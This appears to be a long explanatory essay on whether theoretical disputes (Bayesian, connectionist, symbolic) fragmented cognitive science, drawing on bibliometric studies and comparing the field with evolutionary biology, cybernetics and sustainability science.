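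Griffiths and colleagues wanted to begin with the problem, work out its ideal solution, and only then look for procedures and brain mechanisms that approximate it. They thought this left researchers free to find out what kind of representation people use. In one experiment, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins had some property and judged whether all mammals had it. A model that arranged the species in a family tree predicted the answers better than one that placed them on a kind of map. When people learned that a type of artifact had been found near Houston, Durham and Orlando, and judged whether it would be found near all major American cities, the map model did better. The Bayesians complained that connectionists commit in advance to one kind of representation, the graded pattern of activity over many units.

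McClelland's team replied that the structures in such models might exist only in the modeller's description. An anthill can have an elaborate network of passages, but ants have no blueprint. They carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and the passages are a by-product. Similarly, a child may come to speak grammatically without choosing among possible grammars. If so, researchers who work out the best way to choose a grammar would be studying a problem that no child is solving.

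They had some evidence that the problem alone is not enough to explain behaviour. In one learning task, people drew correct inferences about causes when they had plenty of time to make predictions. When they had to respond quickly to events with the same statistical pattern, they seemed to learn by something more like gradually adjusting connections. The ideal solution is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. Griffiths and his colleagues answered that their approach is compatible with different mechanisms. That is true, but a researcher who wanted to know which mechanism people would use, and when, would have to look below Marr's first level.

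Memory research provided a better example of what we can learn from studying mechanisms. Connectionist networks that have to learn new facts quickly tend to overwrite old ones. This defect led McClelland and two colleagues to propose in 1995 that the brain has two learning systems, a fast one in the hippocampus and a slow one in the neocortex. An abstract description of what memory is for would have given nobody a reason to expect the conflict between fast and slow learning.

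Both teams used probabilities and wanted an account that eventually covered all three levels, and McClelland and colleagues denied that they were recommending a purely bottom-up strategy. The teams disagreed mainly about how to state the problem. Both could ask how children come to speak as adults do. But asking which grammar best accounts for the sentences a child hears assumes that the child is inferring a grammar, and McClelland's team rejected that assumption.

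### Could a Bayesian model be wrong?

Other critics complained that Bayesians could explain anything. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argued that Bayesian modellers made assumptions about the environment but seldom measured it, and ignored much of what psychologists knew about mental processes. They compared the approach to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that no such fundamentalists existed. They said Bayesians already compared competing models and studied both procedures and the brain.

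Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, made the complaint more specific. Objects often seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss and his colleagues explained this with a prior probability that favours slow movement and counts for more when the visual evidence is weak. They admitted they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that at higher speeds, objects can seem to move faster when contrast is low. Two Bayesians responded that their model could fit such results with a prior that increased at high speeds.

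This is a fair criticism of that explanation, because a prior that modellers can choose after seeing the results does little more than redescribe them. The criticism is less convincing against the whole approach, since some Bayesians measure the prior separately. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected statistics on everyday quantities, such as how long people live, and predicted people's guesses directly from them.

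In their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis, Griffiths and colleagues pointed out that connectionists also have plenty of freedom, because they choose the network's design, the learning rule and the training examples. Rumelhart and McClelland, for instance, decided which verbs to present first. But Griffiths and colleagues relied most on a distinction between models and frameworks. They argued that a model of a particular ability can be false, but that people should judge a framework, which is a set of tools for making models, by whether it leads to new and successful ones. They cited Lakatos in support.

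The distinction is sound, but it weakens the claim that Bayesians have given cognitive science a shared theory. A theory here is a substantive claim about the mind, and Griffiths and his colleagues denied that their framework included one. They did not hold that people are optimal or that particular processes go on in people's heads. Bowers and Davis had separated "methodological" Bayesians, who use ideal solutions as a benchmark, from "theoretical" Bayesians, who think the mind itself stores prior probabilities and multiplies them by likelihoods, at least approximately. Griffiths and his colleagues suspected that there might be no theoretical Bayesians in this sense.

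They did claim to explain *why* people behave as they do, in terms of what the behaviour achieves. In reply, Bowers and Davis (2012) suspected that some of these explanations amounted only to saying that people perform nearly optimally. In the number game, at least, the explanation goes further. It shows that the four examples are such strong evidence because the concept they came from is small, and it predicts that people should become less confident if they learn that somebody chose the examples differently.

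### One equation, many causes

Colombo and Hartmann ask what Bayesians have unified when the same equation fits many phenomena. Their main example is the combination of information from different senses. Suppose a block looks 50 millimetres tall but feels 55 millimetres tall. Sight is the more reliable sense here. Its estimates have a variance, or amount of scatter, of 1, and those from touch have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height was more probable than another beforehand, the best estimate weights each sense by one divided by its variance. The weights are 1 and 1/4, so sight counts for 80% and touch for 20%:

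0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 millimetres

The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, so it is more reliable than either sense alone.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this in 2002 by asking people which of two objects was taller. When they made the visual information noisier, people relied more on touch, and their judgements varied about as much as the equation predicts. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert found that the same equation described how people point at a target when their hand is hidden and they get only a blurred glimpse of its position. Robert Sorkin and his colleagues used a version of it for groups of three to ten people who had to decide together whether a faint signal was present. In the ideal group, each member's opinion counts in proportion to their reliability. Real groups generally did better than their members alone, but fell short of the ideal as they got larger.

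The same equation applies to several people discussing a decision and to one brain combining sight and touch, because both involve combining uncertain pieces of information. The mechanisms, however, are different. Colombo and Hartmann conclude that Bayesian unification comes from the mathematics and not from any hypothesis about a common cause. Newton's theory of gravitation, by contrast, traced falling stones, the tides and the orbits of the planets to the same force.

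A shared equation can still help researchers find causes. Christopher Fetsch and his colleagues trained macaques to judge which way they were moving from what they saw and from their sense of balance, and recorded neurons in a brain area that receives both signals. The neurons added the two signals, giving more weight to the more reliable one, much as expected from the equation for behaviour. An earlier neural model had predicted fixed weights, and comparing it with the recordings helped the researchers work out which of its assumptions was wrong.

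Milkowski and Hohol (2021), in *Explanations in Cognitive Science*, would distinguish this kind of success from unification in the strongest sense. They use "integration" for collaboration, possibly temporary, between disciplines or theories. Unification can mean a complete theory of the mechanisms and representations behind all cognition, or a single grand principle. The macaque study integrated psychology and neuroscience without requiring such a theory or principle.

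### Priors inside networks

More recent work has combined Bayesian models with the neural networks that McClelland's team preferred. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did so in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025) because Bayesian models can learn from a few examples but struggle with large amounts of realistic data, while neural networks handle such data well but usually need a lot of it.

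McCoy and Griffiths first defined a prior over simple artificial languages, such as one made up of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They generated many languages from this prior and had a network learn each one from a small sample. After each attempt, they adjusted the network's initial weights so that it would learn the next language more easily. By the end, these initial weights served as the prior. The network could learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, roughly as a Bayesian model does, and it could also learn from millions of words of English.

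This network contains no list of possible grammars and never applies Bayes' rule. People could therefore behave like Bayesian learners without literally considering hypotheses, as both sides had allowed in 2010. But the useful prior came from a model researchers had built from symbolic parts. The result doesn't show whether children have anything like that prior or where they would get it.

In *The Laws of Thought* (2026), a history for general readers, Griffiths presents rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability as complementary mathematical traditions in the study of the mind. The 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis had already suggested how these traditions might fit together, with a network showing how the brain could solve a problem and a Bayesian model showing why the solution makes sense. Researchers can divide the work this way and still disagree about what the network's states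 represent, or whether the Bayesian model describes the right problem.

### Was it the old theory again?

Many Bayesian models use grammars, logical rules or family trees as hypotheses, bringing back the symbolic structure that connectionists had given up. Griffiths and his colleagues claimed the same advantage for these models that Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed for symbols, the ability to build endless new thoughts out of a few parts. McClelland's team classed the models as symbolic, and McClelland (2010), writing separately, granted that they "advance the state of symbolic approaches". The models added uncertainty to the classical approach, in which a rule either applies or doesn't, by letting a learner hold several rules at once and believe each to some degree.

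Bayes' rule does not require symbols, though. The hypotheses can also be the possible settings of a network's weights. Griffiths and his colleagues pointed out that the standard way of training a network can count as a search for the most probable weights, if one treats the network's errors as a measure of likelihood. So a classicist and a connectionist can both use Bayesian mathematics and still disagree about structured expressions.

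Strictly speaking, a model at Marr's first level does not imply either part of the broad theory, that the mind represents things and that it computes. A behaviourist could accept that people's choices in the number game match Bayes' rule and refuse to say anything about what goes on inside them. In practice, Bayesian psychologists go further. One of the questions Griffiths and his colleagues most wanted to answer was which representations lie behind people's inferences. They took the broad theory for granted, much as the editors of the Sloan report had, and used new mathematics to work out its details.

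The mathematics of Bayesian models is a shared method. Its users need only believe that ideal reasoning is a helpful comparison for what people do, and statisticians and economists use it without any theory of the mind. It could still keep researchers reading one another's work, as computer simulation had in the 1970s. But McClelland's team shared much of the mathematics and still rejected the Bayesians' account of what learners do.

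A few people have made a claim strong enough to count as a theory. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that the whole brain works to minimise a single quantity, which roughly measures how badly its predictions fit its sensory input. He has written that on this view nearly every aspect of the brain's anatomy and physiology "starts to make sense". Andy Clark, the philosopher of the extended mind, welcomed models of this kind as a partner for embodied approaches because they bring perception, action and attention under one framework. If most cognitive scientists accepted Friston's principle, they would again share a theory, one more specific than the broad theory of the 1970s. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that the evidence does not justify taking such a theory as literally true, and that the Bayesian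 approach is no simpler or more unifying than its rivals.

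## Did the disputes over theory cause cognitive science to fragment?

By 2019 cognitive scientists had argued for more than thirty years over whether to explain the mind in terms of symbols, networks, bodies or probabilities. The only theory most of them shared was the broad one that the mind represents things and computes. That year Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and five colleagues declared the field a failure and named the disputes over its theory among the causes.

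### Four indicators

*What happened to cognitive science?* uses four kinds of data. Two came from the journal *Cognitive Science*: the departments of everyone who had written its 1,020 articles since 2000, and the citations between it and other journals in 2000, 2007 and 2014. The other two were the subjects in which university teachers of cognitive science had taken their doctorates, and the course requirements for undergraduate degrees in the field in North America.

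Psychologists dominated the journal, and its citations also linked it to psychology. Fewer than a tenth of the authors' affiliations were with cognitive science departments or programmes. Universities agreed so little on a curriculum that Núñez and colleagues wondered what an employer could expect a graduate to know. They concluded that the field had begun as several disciplines working side by side and had never merged into a single discipline.

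To explain this, they borrowed Lakatos's terms and argued that cognitive scientists had challenged their field's hard core from within and "to some extent refuted" it. In a passage reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *Is cognitive science washed up?* (2019), they add other causes: the failure of classical artificial intelligence (AI) to cope with common sense and everyday language, the difficulty of bringing in anthropology, and developments in brain research and genetics. The four indicators do not test any of these explanations. For example, a count of departments can show that psychologists write most of the articles, but not whether disputes over representation contributed to that.

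### What the critics objected to

*Topics in Cognitive Science*, the Cognitive Science Society's second journal, published eleven commentaries. Several commentators accepted that psychology dominates. Schunn had found the same thing two decades earlier, but in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (2019) he objected to the way the study grouped journals. Its method, hierarchical cluster analysis, joins the journals whose citations are most alike, then joins the resulting groups until all the journals form a single tree. Each journal can sit on only one branch. Suppose that 40% of a journal's citations link it to psychology, 35% to computer science and 25% to linguistics. The tree will probably place it with psychology and leave out the other 60%. Schunn thought a map or a network would suit a journal for several disciplines better, because such a journal ought to have links in several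 directions.

He also noticed a change in the published trees that the study's conclusion doesn't mention. Between 2000 and 2014, the core journals of cognitive science moved closer together and further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. Psychologists may write most of the articles, but they seem to be writing for a distinct community.

Schunn also doubted that an agreed curriculum was a good test, because psychology might fail it. Physicists teach beginners material mostly more than a century old, while psychologists still disagree about whether people forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere. A small department also cannot be strong in six disciplines, so it makes sense for one department to specialise in linguistics and another in neuroscience.

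Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, thought the researchers had looked at the wrong journal, or at least should have looked at a second one too. Their clearest example of a missing discipline was her own, anthropology. They had found no anthropologists teaching cognitive science and no degree that required an anthropology course. Bender searched the titles and keywords of 442 contributions to themed collections in *Topics in Cognitive Science* and found that 12% dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. Counting citations to anthropology journals would miss much of this work. In a 2008 article on how people in rural Madagascar understand death, over half of the 51 sources were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals.

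Her figures show that some cognitive scientists are interested in culture. They are weaker evidence of the field's overall balance, because the editors of *Topics* deliberately seek out neglected subjects. The largest collection she counted was about whether anthropology had a role in cognitive science.

As the first section described, Cooper rejected Lakatos's standard as unsuitable for a whole discipline. Gentner went further and counted the lack of a single theory as a strength. She pointed out that the early field hardly studied animal minds or children's development, and that a field with a fixed framework might have missed both. She may be right, but nobody can check what the field would have missed under a stricter theory. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, thought the field was thriving. According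 to *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, the field was alive and well but had not taken the path its founders expected.

In their 2020 reply to the commentaries, Núñez and colleagues repeated that the disciplines were out of balance and the curriculum inconsistent, and they insisted that cognitive science had no coherent conceptual core. That last claim is about theory, on which their data provided the least evidence.

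### Is there a conceptual core?

The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery looked for the core more directly, by asking 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers how they would describe various cases of a brain responding to something. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, they report that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain which brain activity involves representation. The respondents preferred to describe the cases in terms of causes, and those from different disciplines differed little in how they used the word "representation".

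This result counts against the view that "the mind represents things" is a working theory most of the field shares, because people who use a theory every day should know roughly when it applies. It also doesn't fit the picture of a field split into opposing schools, since confident believers and confident sceptics would both have given clear answers. Researchers seem instead to share a word without having settled its meaning. But the survey asked only about brains, and a psychologist could be sure that people have mental images without knowing which neurons carry them. There is also no similar survey from 1978 to compare it with, so the uncertainty may be as old as the field.

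Studies of vocabulary show clearer divisions. In 2018 Pablo Contreras Kallens and Rick Dale analysed the abstracts of more than a thousand papers connected with rival theories in cognitive science. Each theory's wording was distinct enough for a statistical model to predict fairly well which theory a paper belonged to. Some of these differences are unavoidable, since a Bayesian has to write about priors and a connectionist about weights. Authors with different vocabularies may still read each other, as Pinker and Prince read Rumelhart and McClelland. In 2017 Richard Gao, one of Núñez's co-authors, and two colleagues used text-mining to study how researchers group terms for mental processes. The groupings in cognitive science did not always hold in neuroscience.

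Even "cognitive" has come to mean different things in different fields. According to the discussion that New Savanna quotes, in psychology it usually refers to the information-processing approach, so textbooks of cognitive psychology may leave out Piaget even though he spent his life studying thought. In linguistics it refers to a school that arose in the 1980s in opposition to Chomsky, whose grammar had helped to found cognitive science.

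More recently, Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Advancing Cognitive Science with LLMs*, describe a field still split into disciplinary and methodological "silos", a description they take mostly from earlier critics. Their most striking figure comes from psychology alone. A database of psychological tests contains more than 38,000 distinct constructs, many of which researchers have used only once or twice. Many of these constructs concern topics such as personality, where it makes little difference whether the mind runs on symbols or networks.

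Cognitive scientists do disagree about theory, and each of the challenges gave some of them a new framework to work in. In that sense the disputes fragmented the field almost by definition. But the field had never been very unified. In 1973, before networks became a serious rival to symbols, Allen Newell complained that research on the mind did not add up. He said his colleagues in experimental psychology tested one opposition after another, such as whether a mental process runs in series or in parallel, and never settled any. He listed two dozen of these oppositions and 59 phenomena, with no theory to connect them. He wanted complete models of how people perform a task, or better still, one model for many tasks.

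Newell was talking about experimental psychology, and cognitive science did not yet have a journal. Allan Collins made a similar complaint when he opened the first issue of the new field's journal, writing that existing journals were "fragmented along old disciplinary lines" (quoted in Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024, *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*). According to the history on Brewminate, psychology, linguistics and the other founding disciplines were themselves fragmenting in the 1950s. Complaints of disunity were part of the reason for starting cognitive science.

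### Did the two sides stop working together?

If a shared theory had been holding people together, those on opposite sides of a dispute should have stopped collaborating. *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (Schunn, Crowley and Okada, 1998) has the best figures from the relevant years. It compares articles in the Society's journal from 1977–81, 1984–88 and 1991–95. The connectionist dispute broke out during the second period and continued into the third. From the second period to the third, the share of articles that combined a computer simulation with experimental data almost doubled. Most of the growth came from researchers who simulated already published results, as Rumelhart and McClelland had done with children's verbs.

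The same team sent questionnaires to people with joint papers at the Society's conferences (Schunn, Crowley and Okada, *Cognitive Science*, book chapter, 2005). In 1994, 47% of these papers had authors from different disciplines, and in 1995, 57% did. The most common mixture was a psychologist with a computer scientist. Authors rated mixed projects no more successful than others. But 56% of people on mixed projects, compared with 39% of those who worked within one discipline, said that challenging each other's ideas was a benefit of the collaboration.

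These figures sort authors by department, so they don't show whether people with different theories work together. A psychologist and a computer scientist who both believe in networks can write papers together for years and never speak to anyone who believes in symbols. A proper test of the prediction would sort authors by theory. The evidence for collaboration across theories is mostly anecdotal, such as the team of connectionists and dynamicists who argued against the Bayesians in 2010.

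In *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community*, Oey, Destefano and colleagues studied co-authorship at the Society's conference up to 2019. They built a network linking any two people who had written a conference paper together. They measured what share of the possible links existed, how often two co-authors of the same person had also worked together, and how large the biggest connected group was. They also looked at whether people chose co-authors who wrote on similar topics. After comparing the results with those for a society of vision scientists, they concluded that cognitive science had become increasingly interdisciplinary since 2000.

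Abburu and Mukherjee reached a gloomier conclusion with a similar method. They linked keywords that appear in the same article and compared the conference with two leading psychology journals. The conference's network was less dense, with 0.09% of the possible links present against 0.14% for the journals, which they took as a sign that its members concentrate on separate sub-fields. But the average keyword had about eight links in both networks. The conference's density was lower because it had more keywords (8,790 against 5,695), and therefore more possible links for each one, so the difference is not evidence of fragmentation.

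There was some separation at the edges of the field, where disputes over theory probably did push people away or keep them away. In the 1990s supporters of "situated cognition" argued that thinking cannot be understood apart from the situation it happens in, and Schunn and colleagues report that the Society tended to favour their opponents, who defended symbolic theories. Some of the radical opponents of representation also had their own journals. But psychologists and computer scientists went on working together at the centre of the field, where the argument over networks was fiercest.

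### Why did psychology take over?

In 1977–81, by Schunn and colleagues' count, computer scientists were 41% of first authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, a larger share than psychologists. In 2002, psychologists were 64%. Gentner extended the trend in 2010 and predicted that only psychologists would be publishing in the journal by 2038.

Cooper later looked at which disciplines authors named when they submitted papers. Gentner gives his figures, which run from 2002 to 2019:

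| Discipline | Share of submissions, first years | Share of submissions, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because authors could name more than one discipline. Psychology's share had stopped growing, while the share for AI and computer science had fallen by more than half, taking them from the biggest group to a small one. The number of computer scientists submitting papers may not have fallen much, because total submissions have risen over the years. If the total had doubled, the number from AI and computer science would have fallen by only about 8%.

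Most of the other disciplines did not leave cognitive science, because few of their members had ever joined it. Philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists each averaged under 5% of the journal's first authors, even in the early years. Linguistics supplied 12% of the works that the journal's authors cited, but linguists wrote only about 2% of the articles. Schunn and colleagues also checked the main articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading linguistics journal, for 1980, 1987 and 1994, and found no citations of *Cognitive Science*. In 1980 the theory based on rules and symbols had no serious rival, and Chomsky's grammar was a famous example of it. If a shared theory could have brought linguists into the field, it should have done so then.

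One reason it didn't may be that linguists were asking a different question. The Society preferred work on performance, which is what people do when they speak or listen. Many linguists study competence, the knowledge of a language that makes performance possible.

In New Savanna's extract, Núñez and his co-authors offer another explanation. They deny that psychology took over the field and suggest that other disciplines gradually lost interest in studying the mind in computational terms. Linguists and anthropologists seem to have lacked that interest from the start. The computational theory would then have been partly a barrier to people who had no use for it, and this explanation does not require any dispute among those who had joined the field.

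The argument depends mostly on computer scientists, who did come in and then leave. Citations of computer science in the journal fell by 40% between 1977–81 and 1984–88. Schunn and colleagues connect this with the founding of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which gave AI researchers their own conference and journal by the early 1980s, before the argument over networks became heated. By 1991–95, when that argument was well under way and the one over embodiment was beginning, citations of computer science had partly recovered. Up to 1995, the only statistically reliable change in authors' departments was a rise in the share from cognitive science, to almost a fifth. Changes in the shares from psychology and computer science were too small to be reliable. Much of computer science's decline therefore came later than the dispute that is supposed to have caused it.

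It is also hard to see how the dispute over neural networks could have caused the fragmentation, because it did not set psychologists against computer scientists. Rumelhart, McClelland and Pinker were all psychologists, and both sides wrote programs. If the field had split over networks, each half would have included both psychologists and computer scientists.

A change in what AI researchers wanted to know explains the fragmentation better than the disputes over theory do. Newell and Simon built programs to find out how people think. A program that only has to recognise speech or recommend a film does not have to work the way the human mind does, and Gentner observes that many AI researchers are now in industry, on projects that do not require them to think about cognition. They did not have to adopt another theory of mind, because their work no longer needed one. This fits the prediction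 that a field with a shared problem will split when some of its members redefine the problem, although the failures of classical AI probably hastened the change. If programs built on the old theory had understood everyday language, engineers would have had a practical reason to stay interested in that theory.

The two groups' standards of evidence differed as well. Schunn and colleagues sampled AI journals from the mid-1990s and found no experiments on people. Many of the papers had neither an experiment nor a simulation, and these typically offered mathematical proofs. Gentner complains that reviewers for the Society's journal and conference kept insisting on new experiments with human subjects, and she asks them to stop. One of the 2005 chapter's three authors chaired the 2002 conference and used criteria meant to suit every discipline, but the programme was still full of psychology. Reviewers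 apply the standards they learned in their own discipline, so once most of them are psychologists, computer scientists have a harder time getting papers accepted.

Neuroscience grew enormously, but outside cognitive science. In 1996 and 1997, no articles in *Cognitive Science* relied on brain imaging or on patients with brain damage. Researchers who used these methods had the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* and several conferences of their own. The main neuroscience meeting drew about 40,000 people, compared with roughly 500 at the cognitive science meeting. Researchers could prefer a bigger audience and colleagues who understood brain imaging without rejecting the computational theory.

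Bender plausibly explains the imbalance between psychology and anthropology by their difference in size. The American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members, while the American Anthropological Association has 10,000, few of whom study cognition. Size explains less about other disciplines. Neuroscientists are plentiful, and between 1990 and 1995 philosophers produced about as many conference papers as psychologists, while linguists produced over 25% more. The imbalance probably depends on how many people in a discipline study the mind and have nowhere better to publish.

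The takeover was also partly a success for the old theory. Cognitive science may have become hard to distinguish from psychology because psychologists accepted so much of it. Gentner writes that psychologists can now propose theories of internal mental structures and build intricate computer models without embarrassment, and gives cognitive science much of the credit. Abburu and Mukherjee compared *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* with two general psychology journals for 2012–2022 and found that eight of the ten most frequent keywords were the same. Psychology departments supplied 57% of first authors in the cognitive science journals and 59% in one of the psychology journals.

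The loss of balance is therefore the best documented of the three things people mean by fragmentation, and the one that disputes over theory did least to cause. Those disputes may have discouraged a few groups, such as supporters of situated cognition, but other causes better explain the main losses.

### Other bonds

If the theory did not keep people together, computer modelling most plausibly did. Schunn and colleagues found that 52% of articles reporting only simulations drew more than a quarter of their references from each of two disciplines, compared with 19% of articles reporting only experiments. People who build models apparently have to read outside their own discipline, whatever they believe about symbols. Modelling also remains the clearest difference between cognitive science and psychology in the keyword study.

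Cooper, however, thinks that computational methods are being used less, and he regards this as a serious loss. The decline may not be permanent. In the 1990s many psychologists were already writing their own simulations, and Wulff and Mata describe a system in which language models propose computational models of people's behaviour and improve them by checking them against data. In several areas the resulting models matched or beat the established ones. If psychologists can get models this way, they will depend less on computer scientists and have one less reason to talk to them.

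Having a common opponent in behaviourism also helped unite the field. Núñez and colleagues describe the cognitive revolution as largely a rebellion against it. But *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* finds that the pattern of works cited together changed most between about 1955 and 1975, so the rebellion had largely succeeded in psychology before the Cognitive Science Society existed. The Society's conference then grew from 34 presentations in 1979 to 199 in 1992. Opposition to behaviourism can explain why people came together in the 1950s, but it hardly explains why more of them kept coming in the 1980s, during a fierce argument about neural networks.

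Gentner prefers to compare cognitive scientists to people who speak different languages and are trying to solve a common problem. They will never merge their languages into one, but each can learn a second or a third, and the most useful conversations will be between two or three people at a time. The evidence on collaboration fits this comparison rather well. So does the case of linguistics, which many cognitive scientists learned to read although few linguists took part in the field.

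The weakness of the comparison is that "How does the mind work?" is too broad a problem to draw researchers to any particular conference. Tens of thousands of neuroscientists work on it without attending the Society's. In the 1990s, Takeshi Okada and his colleagues interviewed 21 cognitive scientists about their collaborations. One said he watched whether a possible partner's eyes shone at the right moments in a conversation. He used this "shining eye test" to find out whether they could "share interesting problems".

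## What happened to other fields founded on a theory or a problem?

Disputes over theory did less to reshape cognitive science than a change in what AI researchers wanted to know, but that is only one field, so it helps to compare four others. The biologists who worked out the modern account of evolution shared a theory, as did the founders of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. Evolutionary biologists still work in one field, while the cyberneticians mostly dispersed into others. Sustainability science and operational research both began with practical problems. Sustainability science has grown enormously, but a pioneer of operational research declared its American branch dead in 1978.

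### Evolution

In the early twentieth century, biologists agreed that evolution had happened but disagreed about how. Many geneticists studied mutations with large, obvious effects and thought that new species might arise in jumps. Systematists, who classify living things, saw that populations varied gradually from one region to the next. Some palaeontologists thought that only an inner drive could explain long trends in the fossils.

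Mathematical work on populations in the 1920s and early 1930s suggested a way to reconcile these views. If carriers of one version of a gene leave 1% more offspring than carriers of the other, then in the simplest model the ratio of the first version to the second grows by 1% each generation. At that rate, the first version goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. A breeder would hardly notice the change from year to year, but in an animal that breeds annually it takes less than a thousand years, which is very little time in the fossil record. Small mutations could therefore add up to the gradual differences that systematists saw, and palaeontologists did not need an inner drive to explain the trends they found.

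Theodosius Dobzhansky, a geneticist who had begun by classifying ladybirds, set out a combined theory of evolution in *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937). Mutations supply variation, selection and chance change how common each variant is, and populations that stop interbreeding can diverge until they are separate species. Darden (2006), in *Relations Among Fields in the Evolutionary Synthesis*, calls this a multilevel theory because it combines knowledge from fields that study different levels of organisation. Ernst Mayr extended it to systematics in 1942 and George Gaylord Simpson to palaeontology in 1944.

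These biologists shared a problem before they had the theory. Darden describes the synthesis as a solution to the problem of the origin of species, which people had been trying to solve for years. In *Unifying Biology*, Smocovitis quotes a participant who remembered that "we all had the same goal" and that a united picture emerged once they had combined their knowledge. In 1943 the American National Research Council set up a Committee on Common Problems of Genetics, Paleontology, and Systematics.

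Darden adds that if one of the earlier theories had been correct, evolutionary studies would now consist of different fields. This matters to anyone who hopes to found a field on a theory, because nobody in 1890 could have known that explaining evolution would require genetics, which did not yet exist.

Later disputes did not break the field up. According to *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection*, Julian Huxley recommended natural selection in 1942 as the principle that could integrate biology's diverse fields. In 1968 Motoo Kimura argued that most molecular evolution comes from equally good variants spreading by chance, not from selection. The two sides argued fiercely, but they used the same mathematics of populations and wanted to explain the same molecular data. In *The modern theory of biological evolution*, Kutschera describes the synthesis as still continuing,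 with molecular biology now among the contributing fields.

Institutions may deserve some of the credit. The Society for the Study of Evolution dates from 1946 and its journal from 1947, so the field had somewhere to argue by the time Kimura wrote. But the theory did not bring in everyone it might have. Embryologists had little part in the synthesis, and many biologists turned to the evolution of development only decades later. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt uses that later research as a case study in *Beyond reduction and pluralism*. He argues that the problem determines which disciplines have to combine, and that solving it does not necessarily require a stable synthesis of fields.

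### Cybernetics

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In 1943 he, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour in animals and machines depends on feedback, in which a system corrects itself using the gap between its goal and its present state. One of their examples was a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

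Simple arithmetic shows how feedback could cause this. Suppose a hand starts 10 centimetres to the right of its target and repeatedly corrects its position. If each correction is half the error, the error shrinks to 5 centimetres, then 2.5. If each correction is 1.8 times the error, the hand overshoots to 8 centimetres on the left, then 6.4 on the right, and eventually settles. At 2.2 times the error, it goes 12 centimetres to the left, then 14.4 to the right, and never settles. The same calculation applies to a gun turret or a badly adjusted thermostat.

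This generality attracted people from many fields. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences where mathematicians and engineers met neurophysiologists, psychiatrists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Systems theory, which is closely related, is Schmidt's main example of research that forms around a theory.

Engineers, physiologists and some family therapists still use the theory of feedback, which nobody refuted, but few of them call themselves cyberneticians. An engineer who wanted a steadier gun and an anthropologist who wanted to understand a ritual could both apply the idea without needing each other's results, so once they had learned it, they could return to their own fields. Geneticists and palaeontologists, by contrast, needed to know whether their findings were compatible, because both were studying the same history of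 life.

Personalities and money also contributed to the decline of cybernetics. Wiener refused to do military research after the war, and in the early 1950s he broke with Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences. John McCarthy later said he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois closed in the 1970s after losing its military funding. Cybernetics might have survived as a field with a few well-endowed departments, even if its members' questions had little in common.

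### Sustainability science

Sustainability science takes from politics the problem of how to meet people's present needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. An ecologist and an economist may explain the collapse of a fishery differently, but both want the fish to last. A news item from Oak Ridge National Laboratory called it a bold idea to create a field "out of thin air" because society needed one, and said the risk had been worthwhile.

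A 2011 study by Bettencourt and Kaur collected sustainability science's publications and mapped which authors had written papers together. In a young field, such a map usually shows many small, separate groups. These groups join up as people find co-authors outside their own group, and eventually most authors belong to one "giant component", in which a chain of co-authors connects any two people. Sustainability science had been growing very rapidly since the late 1980s, but its giant component appeared only around 2000.

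Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, used data on the field from 1974 to 2009, covering 20,455 publications and 36,984 authors. The number of co-authorship links grew roughly as the number of authors raised to the power 1.27. When the number of authors doubled, the number of links therefore rose to about 2.4 times its previous level, or about 21% more links per author. By contrast, in cold fusion, one of eight fields studied by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, links grew only about as fast as authors.

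Fields of very different kinds go through the same change:

| Field | Authors when the giant component began to form | Links per author at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapie and prions | 60 | 2.9 |
| String theory | 79 | 1.2 |
| Sustainability science | 5,054 | 3.0 |
| Nanotechnology | 5,605 | 4.0 |

String theorists share a theory, while prion researchers share an object, the misfolded proteins behind scrapie and similar diseases. A giant component therefore shows that researchers are connected, but not what brought them together. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare a network at this stage to blobs on a line, meaning close-knit groups with only a few people linking each to the next. An engineer at one end can be so far removed from an ecologist at the other that they may never have heard of each other.

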